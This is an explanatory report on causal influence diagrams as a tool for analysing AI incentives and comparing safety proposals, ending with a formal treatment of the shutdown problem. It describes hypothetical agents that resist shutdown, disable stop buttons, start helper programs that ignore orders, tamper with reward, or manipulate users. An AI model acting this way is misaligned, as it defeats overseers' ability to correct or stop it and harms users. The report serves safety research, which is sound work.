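# Causal influence diagrams as a common language for comparing proposals that remove unwanted incentives

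## What a causal influence diagram shows

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It has a node for each choice an agent makes, each quantity that counts towards the agent's score, and anything else that matters in the situation. An arrow into a choice represents information the agent has when it chooses, and all other arrows run from causes to effects. For the first few decades that people drew such diagrams, the agent was usually a person. In AI safety research, the agent is a machine learning system, and researchers use the diagram to work out which parts of the world the system would benefit from influencing.

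They often do so because someone has proposed a way to remove that incentive. An incentive-removal proposal changes an agent's objective, information or surroundings so that it no longer gains by influencing something its designers want it to leave alone. Three cases are common.

The first problem is the off-switch. An agent that earns its score by finishing a task loses out when someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from Thornley's version of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press. The paper drops the requirement not to cause the press, on the ground that an agent heading for a catastrophe may do well to invite its own shutdown. The second problem is reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with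 whatever produces it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) mention that the right sequence of moves in Super Mario makes the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to give itself points without playing. The third is the self-fulfilling forecast. A trusted system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors flee, and the company goes bankrupt as a result, so the system gets full marks for accuracy.

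Researchers have proposed fixes for all three incentives, but in different forms. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues say that work on such incentives often relied on philosophical argument or on a mathematical model built for one particular incentive. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) had the same complaint about safety proposals generally, writing in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that they rest on "differing concepts and assumptions". For example, one proposal might compensate an agent for being switched off, while another might have it plan as if the switch did nothing. Without a shared notation, it is hard even to ask precisely whether these are two ideas or the same idea in two notations.

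### The notation on one example

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a content recommender, an algorithm that picks posts to show a user and that its designers score on clicks. The designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, without feeding the user polarising material to make their clicks more predictable.

The diagram has five nodes connected by six arrows. The posts are the decision node, which most papers draw as a square. Clicks are the utility node, drawn as a diamond or an octagon depending on the paper. The other three are chance nodes, called "structure nodes" in some papers: the user's original opinion, the platform's model of that opinion, and the user's opinion after reading the posts.

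| Arrow | Kind | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| original opinion → model of opinion | causal | the platform's model depends on what the user thinks |
| model of opinion → posts | information link | the algorithm can base its choice on the model |
| original opinion → later opinion | causal | people carry their views forward |
| posts → later opinion | causal | reading the posts can change those views |
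| posts → clicks | causal | some posts attract more clicks than others |
| later opinion → clicks | causal | what the user thinks affects what the user clicks |

No arrow runs from the original opinion to the posts, because the algorithm has access only to the platform's model of that opinion. Diagrams usually show information links as dotted lines to distinguish them from causal arrows. Opinion has two nodes because a CID cannot contain loops. Posts change opinions, and opinions affect which posts come next, so a single opinion node would create a loop. Anything that changes over time therefore needs a separate node for each moment.

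An arrow makes only the weak claim that the first variable *may* influence the second. Leaving out every directed path between them is a strong claim that it can't. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the rule that a directed path should lead from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. A modeller who draws no directed path from "posts" to "later opinion" is claiming that no choice of posts could change the user's mind.

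The rule still leaves many choices open, especially how much to include in one node. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning (training by reward) has a single node for the state of the world at each time step. To show reward tampering, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues separate the reward function from the rest of the state and give it its own node. Both diagrams can accurately describe the same system, but only the more detailed one can show tampering. So when the diagrams of two proposals differ, the reason may only be that one diagram is more detailed.

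The graph does not specify how the agent chooses. A *policy* is a rule that takes the information available at the decision and returns a choice, possibly with some randomness. The recommender's policy takes the platform's model of the user and returns a selection of posts. Given a policy $\pi$, the *expected utility* $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ is the average total of the utility nodes, and an *optimal policy* is any policy that maximises this average. Claims about incentives are claims about optimal policies, and so assume a perfectly rational agent. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues admit that this is almost never realistic, but defend it as the limit that increasingly capable systems approach.

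### The numbers behind the graph

The recommender's graph contains no quantities. To compute anything one needs a *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), which Everitt, Carey and colleagues define as four things together:

- the CID itself;
- for each node, a hidden random variable that stands for everything the model leaves out, such as the user's mood that day;
- for each node except the decision, a function that fixes its value from its parents and its hidden variable;
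- a probability distribution over the hidden variables, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness is in the hidden variables. Once their values are set, a function determines each of the other variables except the decision, which has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy.

Many SCIMs share one graph, and they can disagree about what an optimal agent does. Take a cut-down recommender with three nodes (posts, opinion, clicks) and a user who starts out moderate. Political posts polarise this user if a hidden fair coin lands heads. Apolitical posts never do. Here are two sets of invented click counts:

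| Posts | Opinion | Clicks, first SCIM | Clicks, second SCIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| apolitical | moderate | 4 | 4 |
| apolitical | polarised | 1 | 1 |
| political | moderate | 2 | 2 |
| political | polarised | 8 | 3 |

Apolitical posts bring 4 clicks in both models. Political posts bring an average of ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 clicks in the first and ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5 in the second. An optimal recommender therefore shows political posts in the first model, risking polarising the user, and apolitical posts in the second, even though the two models have the same graph and differ in only one number.

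*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many underlying models fit the same causal diagram, and that in practice a learner has only the diagram's assumptions, not the full model. A graph can therefore rule out an incentive in every model that fits it, but can only show that an incentive is *possible*. It also doesn't measure an incentive's strength, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge. But one can still use a graph when the model's numerical values are unknown, as they nearly always are for systems that nobody has built yet.

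### Intervening, observing and asking what would have happened

Suppose half of a platform's users arrive polarised and stay that way, while the rest arrive moderate and each have a probability of ½ of becoming polarised if shown political posts. The platform's model of its users is accurate, and its current policy shows political posts only to users who are already polarised. All users who received political posts are therefore polarised. If the platform showed political posts to everyone instead, 75% of users would be polarised, because half arrived that way and half of the rest would become polarised.

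The first number comes from *observing* that the posts are political, and the second from an *intervention*, written do(posts = political). Only the observation is evidence about the user's original opinion, because the policy chose the posts in response to that opinion. Formally, do(X=x) replaces the function that sets X with the constant x and leaves every other function and all the hidden variables unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into X. Smoking is the classic example. If smoking causes lung cancer, taking it up raises your risk. If instead a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, smokers get cancer more often, but taking up smoking doesn't change your risk.

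Interventions also let us describe the value a variable *would* have had. $O_d$ is the opinion the user would hold if the posts were d, with the hidden variables unchanged. This is a *potential response*, and one potential response can be nested inside another. In the first SCIM above, the optimal recommender shows political posts and expects 5 clicks. If it showed the same political posts to a user with the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, it would expect only 2 clicks, because that user is moderate. Three of the five expected clicks thus depend on the change of opinion. Such quantities, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues write as $\mathcal{U}_{O_d}$, make it possible to define precisely when an agent uses one variable as a means to its score.

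Counterfactuals like these are also why a SCIM is built from functions, even though ordinary conditional probabilities would be simpler. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013, dating from 1994) gives an example in which Bob does the same as Ann 90% of the time, whether she goes to a party or stays away. Tonight, neither went. If Bob sometimes misses parties Ann attends because of illness or a deadline, the probability that he would have gone tonight if Ann had is 90%. If he misses them only because he is sometimes angry with Ann and then does the opposite of whatever she does, that probability is 100%, because he would have gone tonight if he were angry, so he must not be. Both cases have the same graph (Ann → Bob) and the same conditional probabilities, and differ only in the mechanism.

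One can draw such a question as a *twin network*, which has one copy of every variable for the actual world and another for the hypothetical world, except that both worlds share the same hidden variables. In the hypothetical world, any variable the question changes has no incoming arrows and is set to its new value. Evidence from the actual world (Bob is absent) carries information about the shared hidden variable (his temper), which affects the prediction in the hypothetical world. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) presents the construction as a way to avoid first updating the distribution of all the hidden variables, a computationally demanding step in the usual calculation. For safety proposals, its appeal is mostly visual, because one diagram can show an agent's score in one world and the effects of its actions in the other.

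### From decision analysis to safety proposals

Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the influence diagram to the mid-1970s, when it replaced unwieldy decision trees as a picture of what a person has to decide and what they will know at the time. The arrows did not have to be causal. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, report that decision analysts avoided causality largely because nobody had offered them a precise definition. That paper, which is from 1994 despite its 2013 date, proposed one and introduced the name "causal influence diagram" for diagrams that satisfy it.

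Their condition is weaker than the one used here. It requires only that no decision can change a node once its parents are held fixed. If political posts always polarise users and apolitical posts never do, the posts fully determine opinion. One can then remove the arrow from opinion to clicks, redraw clicks as a function of posts alone, and still meet the condition. The redrawn graph predicts the right number of clicks for every policy, but it omits the path through the user's opinion, which is what a safety researcher wants to see. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give abstract examples of the same failure, and therefore require all arrows other than information links to reflect real causal structure.

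In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid described influence diagrams with functions and hidden variables. Everitt, Carey and colleagues credit him with the original SCIM, under the name "functional influence diagram". Dawid objected that the functions force a modeller to specify deterministic relationships about which the modeller may know nothing, and in Dawid (2014) he still finds it more straightforward to do without them. The Ann and Bob example illustrates the problem, since the choice of function changes the answer and the data cannot show which function is right.

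*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) added the second ingredient, support for more than one agent. It gave each player its own decision and utility nodes, so that one graph could represent a whole game. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) calls this the first synthesis of game theory with causal models in the style of Judea Pearl, and notes that it compactly represents games too large to write out as a tree. Safety researchers use these diagrams when a human is also a player, or when two AI systems debate before a human judge and each is rewarded for winning.

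Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions before a group at the AI company DeepMind used them in 2019 to predict what a trained system would do. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues applied the idea to what they considered the most promising proposals for safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They aimed to model and compare these "frameworks", arguing that a "unified representation permits easy comparison of frameworks and their assumptions". They also hoped the diagrams would serve as an introduction for newcomers.

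The best example compares two ways of teaching an agent what a person wants. In *reward modelling*, a model learns from the person's feedback what to reward, and the agent tries to maximise the reward that model gives. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the person and the agent share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the agent has to infer it from what the person does. The two sound similar in words, but their diagrams differ. In CIRL, an arrow runs directly from the person's preferences to the reward, whereas in reward modelling the path goes through the feedback, which the agent's past behaviour also influences. A reward-modelling agent could therefore raise its score by shaping the feedback people give, while in CIRL changing what people do doesn't change the standard for reward.

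That difference is easier to see in the diagrams than in the original papers. But Everitt, Kumar and colleagues made the comparison mostly by eye, drawing the graphs and pointing out the relevant arrows. The notation is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), on the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, sets out its argument in CIDs.

### The world an agent acts in and the world that scores it

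Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest fixing the recommender by scoring it on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of on actual clicks. The diagram still has an arrow from posts to the user's later opinion, because reading the posts still changes people's minds, but it no longer has one from the later opinion to the score. The algorithm can therefore still polarise people, but doing so no longer raises its score.

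It helps to draw a separate diagram for each of these two facts. The *environment diagram* shows what actually causes what around the agent. The *objective diagram* shows the world, possibly a hypothetical one, in which the agent's actions are scored. Both labels are new to this report. The two diagrams are the same for an ordinary recommender, and the repair changes only the objective diagram.

The nearest precedent is Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, who draws a "learning world", where the agent acts and gathers observations, and a "planning world", a model inside the agent's computer in which it works out the best action. He uses two diagrams because a single CID, in his view, hides details of how such agents work. One of his agents has a stop button that functions in the learning world but has no effect on the agent in the planning world. A familiar worry is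 that a clever enough agent will see that the button stands between it and its reward, and will disable it. Holtman replies that this runs two agents together: only the one in the planning world has that reward function, and there the button stops nothing. (He grants that the agent might still want control of the button for some other reason, for instance as a first step in coercing people.)

An objective diagram can describe either something the agent computes or how designers give reward during training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because a system whose training is over receives no reward and at best behaves as if it did. Designers are therefore free to define that utility in a world that differs from the real one, and a large share of incentive-removal proposals do this. Others leave the utility alone and change the agent's real surroundings,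 for example by putting the reward function where the agent cannot reach it. Both kinds of proposal can look like the same deleted arrow in a single diagram.

An agent that *cannot* influence something cannot harm it, whatever its incentives, but an agent that merely has nothing to gain may still do harm by accident. The repaired recommender, for example, might polarise its users because the posts with the most predicted clicks happen to have that effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also warn that the predictor has to predict what the *original* user would click. If its training data come from people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions will include that shift, and the deployed system will again contain the path through opinion that the designers removed from the diagram. They suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if the platform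 offered it on its own.

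## How to test a diagram for incentives

Scoring the recommender on a model of the user's original opinion deletes the arrow from later opinion to clicks. Showing that this also removes an incentive requires a definition of "incentive" that doesn't mention arrows, and a proof connecting that definition to the arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues provide both for four concepts. *Value of information* is what an agent would gain by seeing a variable before it decides. A *response incentive* exists when every optimal decision rule reacts to a variable. *Value of control* is what the agent would gain by setting a variable at will. An *instrumental control incentive* exists when the agent's actual decision changes its score by influencing the variable.

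Each concept has a formula, which needs the numbers in a SCIM, and a graphical criterion, which needs only the diagram. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that neither requires a full understanding of how the agent works inside.

### Value of information

Let D be the decision and X a variable that D does not affect. Write $V_{\text{seen}}$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach when the agent sees X before deciding, and $V_{\text{unseen}}$ for the highest that any policy can reach without that information link. The value of information of X is the difference:

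$$\mathrm{VoI}(X)=V_{\text{seen}}-V_{\text{unseen}}$$

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) uses the example of an agent that scores 1 for calling a fair coin correctly and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 if it sees the coin and averages 0.5 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.5. An observation with positive value is *material*.

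The graphical criterion uses *d-separation*, a test of whether one variable can carry information about another when one already knows certain others. To apply it, trace every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows:

- In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, information passes through B unless one already knows B.
- In a collider A → B ← C, no information passes unless one knows B or something downstream of B.

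If every path contains a blocked point, the two variables are d-separated, and learning one adds nothing about the other.

The rule for colliders is less obvious. Suppose the agent has to call a coin it can't see, but can see a second, unrelated coin and a light that comes on when the two coins match. Neither the second coin nor the light is useful alone, but together they give the answer. Seeing the second coin is therefore worth 0.5 to an agent that sees the light, and nothing to one that doesn't.

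An observation is *requisite* unless the agent's other observations, together with the decision D, d-separate it from every utility node downstream of D. Testing whether X has value of information means adding the arrow X → D if the diagram lacks it, then checking whether X is requisite. If it isn't, X has no value of information in any SCIM on that graph. If it is, X has positive value of information in at least one.

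Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects only the predictor's input. Of the two inputs, only the school is requisite. Race, which is not an input, has no value of information either, because its only path to the grade goes through the school, which is already an input.

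Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. For the grade predictor, this removes only the link from gender. The deletion doesn't lower the best achievable performance, because some optimal policy always ignores the deleted links. It also removes the paths that run through useless information. Two of the other criteria use the minimal reduction.

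### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to X if some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one possible situation. In the notation of potential responses, there is a value x and a setting ε of the hidden variables for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon).$$

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. A graph allows a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision.

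The grade predictor's reduced diagram still has the path race → high school → predicted grade, so there can be a response incentive on race even though race has no value of information. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, the predictor can no longer respond to race, but observing race would now improve its predictions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when all optimal policies violate *counterfactual fairness*, the requirement that changing the attribute would not change the decision. But designers usually want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the agent stops when told to.

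A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to the variable, which is a demanding condition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a video recommender that knows whether its user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability ½. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and scores 1 if the user watches. The user watches anything that matches their preference or is addictive. One optimal policy is to match the preference, and another is to show everyone addictive content. The second policy doesn't depend on the preference, so there is no response incentive on the preference, even though the diagram allows one.

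### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the function that determines X. Let f be the existing function, g any replacement that uses only the same inputs, and V(g) the highest expected utility that any policy can reach with g in place. The condition is then:

$$\max_{g} V(g) > V(f)$$

A graph allows positive value of control for a variable X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The full diagram can have such a path even when controlling X has no value, because the path can run through the decision. In the grade predictor's full diagram, gender leads to the predicted grade and from there to accuracy, but an optimal predictor can ignore gender, so setting it gains nothing.

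Value of control does not depend on what the agent can do. In the click recommender from the previous section, every variable other than the decision can have it, including the user's original opinion, which no choice of posts affects. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way of causing it. Value of information has the same defect, since a pilot with an irreparably broken altimeter would still benefit from knowing the altitude.

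The instrumental control incentive limits the agent to what its decision can do. It uses the nested potential response $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, which one computes in three steps:

1. Take an optimal policy and the decision it makes.
2. Work out the value that X would have had if the decision had been d instead.
3. Give X that value, keep the original decision everywhere else, and compute the score.

If the expected score changes, the decision was affecting the score by way of X. Formally, X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some information o that the agent might have when it decides, and some alternative decision d, for which these two averages under that policy differ:

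$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid o]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}\mid o]$$

The simplest of the four graphical criteria requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. It is also the most important one for incentive-removal proposals, because they usually aim to stop an agent from using a button, a reward function or a person as a means to its score.

### The recommender in numbers

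Suppose a recommender chooses between a neutral post, which leaves the user's opinion alone, and a provocative post, which shifts it. The click figures here are invented averages per view, treated as fixed payoffs:

| Post | User's opinion | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | original | 0.4 |
| neutral | shifted | 0.5 |
| provocative | original | 0.4 |
| provocative | shifted | 0.7 |

The recommender can reach only the first and last rows by choosing a post, so it chooses the provocative post and scores 0.7. To test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, we keep the provocative post but hold the opinion at the value it would have had after the neutral one. The score falls to 0.4. Because the score changes and there is only one optimal policy, the recommender has the incentive. The whole advantage of the provocative post comes from changing the user's opinion.

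If the recommender is instead scored on clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's original opinion, both posts score 0.4. The provocative post still shifts the user's opinion, but holding the opinion at any other value leaves the score at 0.4. The incentive would be gone whatever numbers the table contained, because the diagram no longer has a path from opinion to the score.

When the model predicts equal clicks for the two posts, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks and may show either one. But the diagram allows that incentive, and the recommender would have it if the predictions differed. For example, if the model rated the provocative post at 0.41, the recommender would always show that post, and would still shift opinions as a side effect.

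Contaminated training data would undo the repair. A frozen model that learned from users whose opinions had already shifted might predict 0.7 for the provocative post, and the recommender would choose it as before. Carey, Langlois and colleagues conclude more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. A contaminated click prediction is such a proxy. The agent has no incentive to influence opinion, but its incentive to raise predicted clicks leads to the same decisions. Designers would have to check the training data to detect the problem, because the "predicted clicks" node looks the same whether or not the data is contaminated.

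An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive without having an incentive to do anything objectionable. In the second SCIM of the previous section, apolitical posts brought 4 clicks from moderate users and 1 from polarised users, while political posts averaged 2.5. The optimal recommender showed apolitical posts and polarised nobody. If it kept showing those posts but users had the opinions that political posts would have produced, half of them would be polarised and its average would fall from 4 to 2.5. By the definition, it therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, which it satisfies by leaving users moderate. Because the formula contains "≠" rather than "<", a positive result shows that the agent's influence on the variable affects its score, but not in which direction the agent will push the variable.

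### What a missing path proves

A graphical criterion is *sound* if it never misses an incentive. For instrumental control incentives, the argument is short. Suppose there is no directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Then one of two things is true:

- No directed path leads from the decision to X. Changing the decision leaves X as it was, so $X_d = X$ and therefore $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}=\mathcal{U}$.
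- No directed path leads from X to any utility node. Changing X leaves the score as it was, so again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}=\mathcal{U}$.

In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal for every setting of the hidden variables, whatever the functions and policy are, so there is no incentive.

A criterion is *complete* if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Proving this requires showing that whenever the path exists, at least one SCIM on that graph has the incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues build one by giving every variable the value 0 or 1, having each node on the path copy the node before it, and setting everything else to 0. In the recommender, a provocative post would count as 1, opinion would copy the post, and clicks would copy the opinion. The optimal decision is 1, which scores 1. If the opinion is held at the value it would have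 had under decision 0, the score is 0.

Completeness is harder to prove for value of information, because a variable can affect utility without being worth knowing. Suppose a coin determines whether a bet pays exactly 1 or has an even chance of paying 0 or 2. The payout depends on the coin, but its average is 1 either way, so seeing the coin doesn't help an agent that maximises average payout. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that earlier work mostly proved soundness, which people needed to simplify decision problems safely. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but according to Everitt, Carey and colleagues, it wrongly treated dependence as enough for positive value.

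Soundness and completeness justify the asymmetry described in the previous section. A missing path rules out the incentive in every SCIM on the graph, but a path shows only that some SCIM on the graph has it. For example, if all four click figures in the table were 0.4, the diagram could keep all its arrows, but there would be no incentive to influence opinion.

This limits what one can conclude from comparing the diagrams of two proposals. If one diagram has the path and the other doesn't, the second proposal has a guarantee that the first lacks, but both may remove the incentive. For example, designers could keep scoring the recommender on real clicks and subtract a penalty of 0.3 whenever the user's opinion shifts. The provocative post would then score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if the opinion shifted and 0.4 if it didn't, the same as the neutral post. That removes the incentive just as the frozen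 model does, though the path from opinion to score is still there. But the penalty has to be exactly right, because at 0.2 the recommender gains by shifting opinions, and at 0.4 it gains by keeping them where they are. The frozen model needs no such calibration, which a reader can see from the missing path in its diagram.

### Several decisions and uncertain arrows

All four theorems assume a single decision. According to Everitt, Carey and colleagues, this is enough for supervised learning and for choosing a whole policy at the start of a sequential task. The theorems don't directly cover an agent's separate moves over time, but one can apply them to a single move by first fixing the agent's policies for the later moves, which turns those decisions into chance nodes.

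In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the first complete criterion for diagrams with several decisions, though only for value of information. Their test deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time and checks again after each deletion, because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. A chance node can have positive value for a decision if and only if its link to that decision remains at the end.

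The hard part was proving that every surviving link can be valuable. Rewarding the agent for matching X is enough when there is one decision, but can fail when there are two. Suppose the agent sees X before both decisions, and the first affects the score only through the second. The agent can then choose anything the first time and match X the second time, so seeing X before the first decision has no value.

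Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a task to the second decision, where the agent must name a position in a secret list of random bits and report the bit there. The agent sees only the bit at the position selected by its first decision. It can therefore be certain of a correct report only if it names that position, which reveals the first decision. The utility function gives one point for a correct report and another if the named position matches X. An agent that sees X at the first decision can score 2, and one that doesn't will average less.

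Their theorem requires the diagram to be *soluble*, meaning that the agent can work out its best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition. Van Merwijk and colleagues use the theorem to confirm that the human's actions can have positive value of information for the robot in CIRL, where only the human knows the reward. They get the same result for a related model in which the human only suggests actions and doesn't affect the world directly.

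Forgetful agents are harder to analyse. In an example from Carey, Lee and Evans, an agent sees the result of a coin flip, makes a first decision, and then has to call the coin while remembering only that decision. By recording the result in its first decision, it scores 1 instead of 0.5. Carey, Lee and Evans prove that one condition in the strongest existing criterion for diagrams with forgetful agents is necessary, but whether the whole criterion is complete remains open. Van Merwijk and colleagues left response and instrumental control incentives in diagrams with several decisions to future work.

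The theorems also take the diagram as given. If a modeller leaves out an arrow that should be there, a proof that there is no incentive does not apply to the real system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues reply that many arrows follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. This is convincing for the arrows into the recommender's score, which its designers wrote, but much less so for the arrow from posts to opinion. They add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

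Measuring an instrumental control incentive raises another difficulty. The 0.4 in the recommender example is the click rate of a user who has seen the provocative post but holds the opinion they would have had after the neutral one. Carey (2024), in his thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls quantities that combine incompatible interventions "cross-world", and reports the criticism that nobody can calculate them from data without assumptions that no experiment could test. One can often still bound them. This difficulty doesn't affect the soundness proof, because when the path is missing, the two sides of the formula are equal under any assumptions about the functions.

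### Incentive and intention

A rival approach starts from what an agent *intends*. Intent depends on the policy the agent actually follows, whereas an instrumental control incentive has to hold for every optimal policy.

In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a causal definition by which an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no possible outcome would be better for it. Ward and colleagues object that, under this definition, an agent can intend things it can't affect. Suppose the user of their video recommender sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest score. The definition then implies that the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, which it can't cause, and not when its choice of video makes them watch.

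Ward and colleagues propose a different test, in which an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be at least as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

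In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables **Y** in a set of situations **W** if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}]$$

and no smaller choice of variables or situations would do. The right-hand side is the alternative's expected score when, in the situations **W**, the variables **Y** take the values that π would have given them. The requirement that nothing smaller would do keeps side effects like Alice's car out of the set.

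Ward and colleagues prove that this kind of intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, namely a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. In a given SCIM, however, either can be present without the other.

We can add a node for craving to the video recommender's diagram, so that addictive content makes the user crave more, and a user with a craving watches whatever is on. Two policies are then optimal, each scoring 1. One always shows addictive content, and the other matches the user's preference. By Ward and colleagues' definition, a recommender that always shows addictive content intends to cause the craving, because an alternative policy, always showing the genre the user dislikes, scores 0 but would score 1 if the user were certain to have the craving. But there is no instrumental control incentive on craving, because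 matching the user's preference scores 1 with or without it.

The click recommender shows the opposite disagreement. It has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, since its score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 without the shift. But it does not intend the change of opinion, because even if the shift were guaranteed, the neutral post would score only 0.5, less than 0.7. It does intend the clicks, because guaranteeing them alone would make the neutral post as good. If the 0.5 in the table were 0.7, it would intend both.

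A diagram with no path rules out both the incentive and the intention, so the choice of definition matters only when a proposal leaves the path in place. The incentive is more useful to designers who don't yet know which optimal policy training will produce, but as the craving example shows, its absence doesn't guarantee that the policy they get will leave the variable alone. Intention is better for judging a system that already exists.

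Ward and colleagues also turn their definition of intention into an experiment, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply it to published results on an agent trained to collect a coin at the far end of a video game level. When experimenters put the coin right in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to collect the coin. They also asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack. It advised the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

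The same test can mislead when the change to the prompt does more than guarantee an outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the extra sentence also drew attention to what the text was about. Taken at face value, however, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives.

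## Off-switch proposals: indifference and uncertainty about human preferences

Proposals for getting an agent to accept its off-switch predate causal influence diagrams. The first dates from 2010, and later ones were presented as payoff formulas, thought experiments and game trees. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, redrew the main ones as causal influence diagrams and tested them all against the same definition of human control. The off-switch is therefore a good first test of how much a graph can show about the differences between proposals.

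### The shutdown problem in five variables

Their running example is a chatbot that earns reward for the time a person spends talking to it. At some point the person may want to stop. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that they never ask, or open a new chat window when they do and carry on. The general form, which Carey and Everitt call a *shutdown problem*, has five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | In the chatbot example |
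|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | the agent's first decision | whether to manipulate the person |
| $H$ | the human's request (0 = shut down, 1 = carry on) | whether the person asks to stop |
| $D_2$ | the agent's second decision | whether to comply |
| $S$ | whether the agent really shuts down (0 = it does) | whether the conversation ends |
| $U$ | the human's utility | how well the person fares |

The diagram contains the directed path $D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$, and a particular problem can have more nodes and arrows. Unlike the utility nodes in earlier diagrams, U measures how good the result is for the human, while the agent may be maximising something else, such as minutes of conversation.

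S is separate from $D_2$ because an agent can decide to shut down but fail to do so. If it used its first decision to start helper programs that ignore orders, those helpers keep running even if it later decides to shut down, and S stays at 1. If the human can pull the plug, an arrow runs directly from H to S, bypassing the agent's decision.

Carey and Everitt ask three things of the agent and the human together:

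- *Obedience*: $P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$. Whatever makes the human ask for a shutdown, the shutdown happens. Because this is an intervention, it covers requests that the human would never in fact have made.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to do better with the agent off. If o is what they observe, then $\mathbb{E}[U\mid o]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid o]$ implies $H=0$.
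- *Caution*: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0$. Shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. The caution requirement rules out agents that would obey any order but arrange never to receive one. For example, if an agent has made itself a hospital's only source of power, a vigilant human will leave it on even if it would obey a shutdown order.

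A shutdown instructable policy never has negative expected utility for the human. When the human would do better with the agent off, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good for the human as shutting down. So $\mathbb{E}[U]\geq\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$, and caution ensures that the right-hand side is at least 0.

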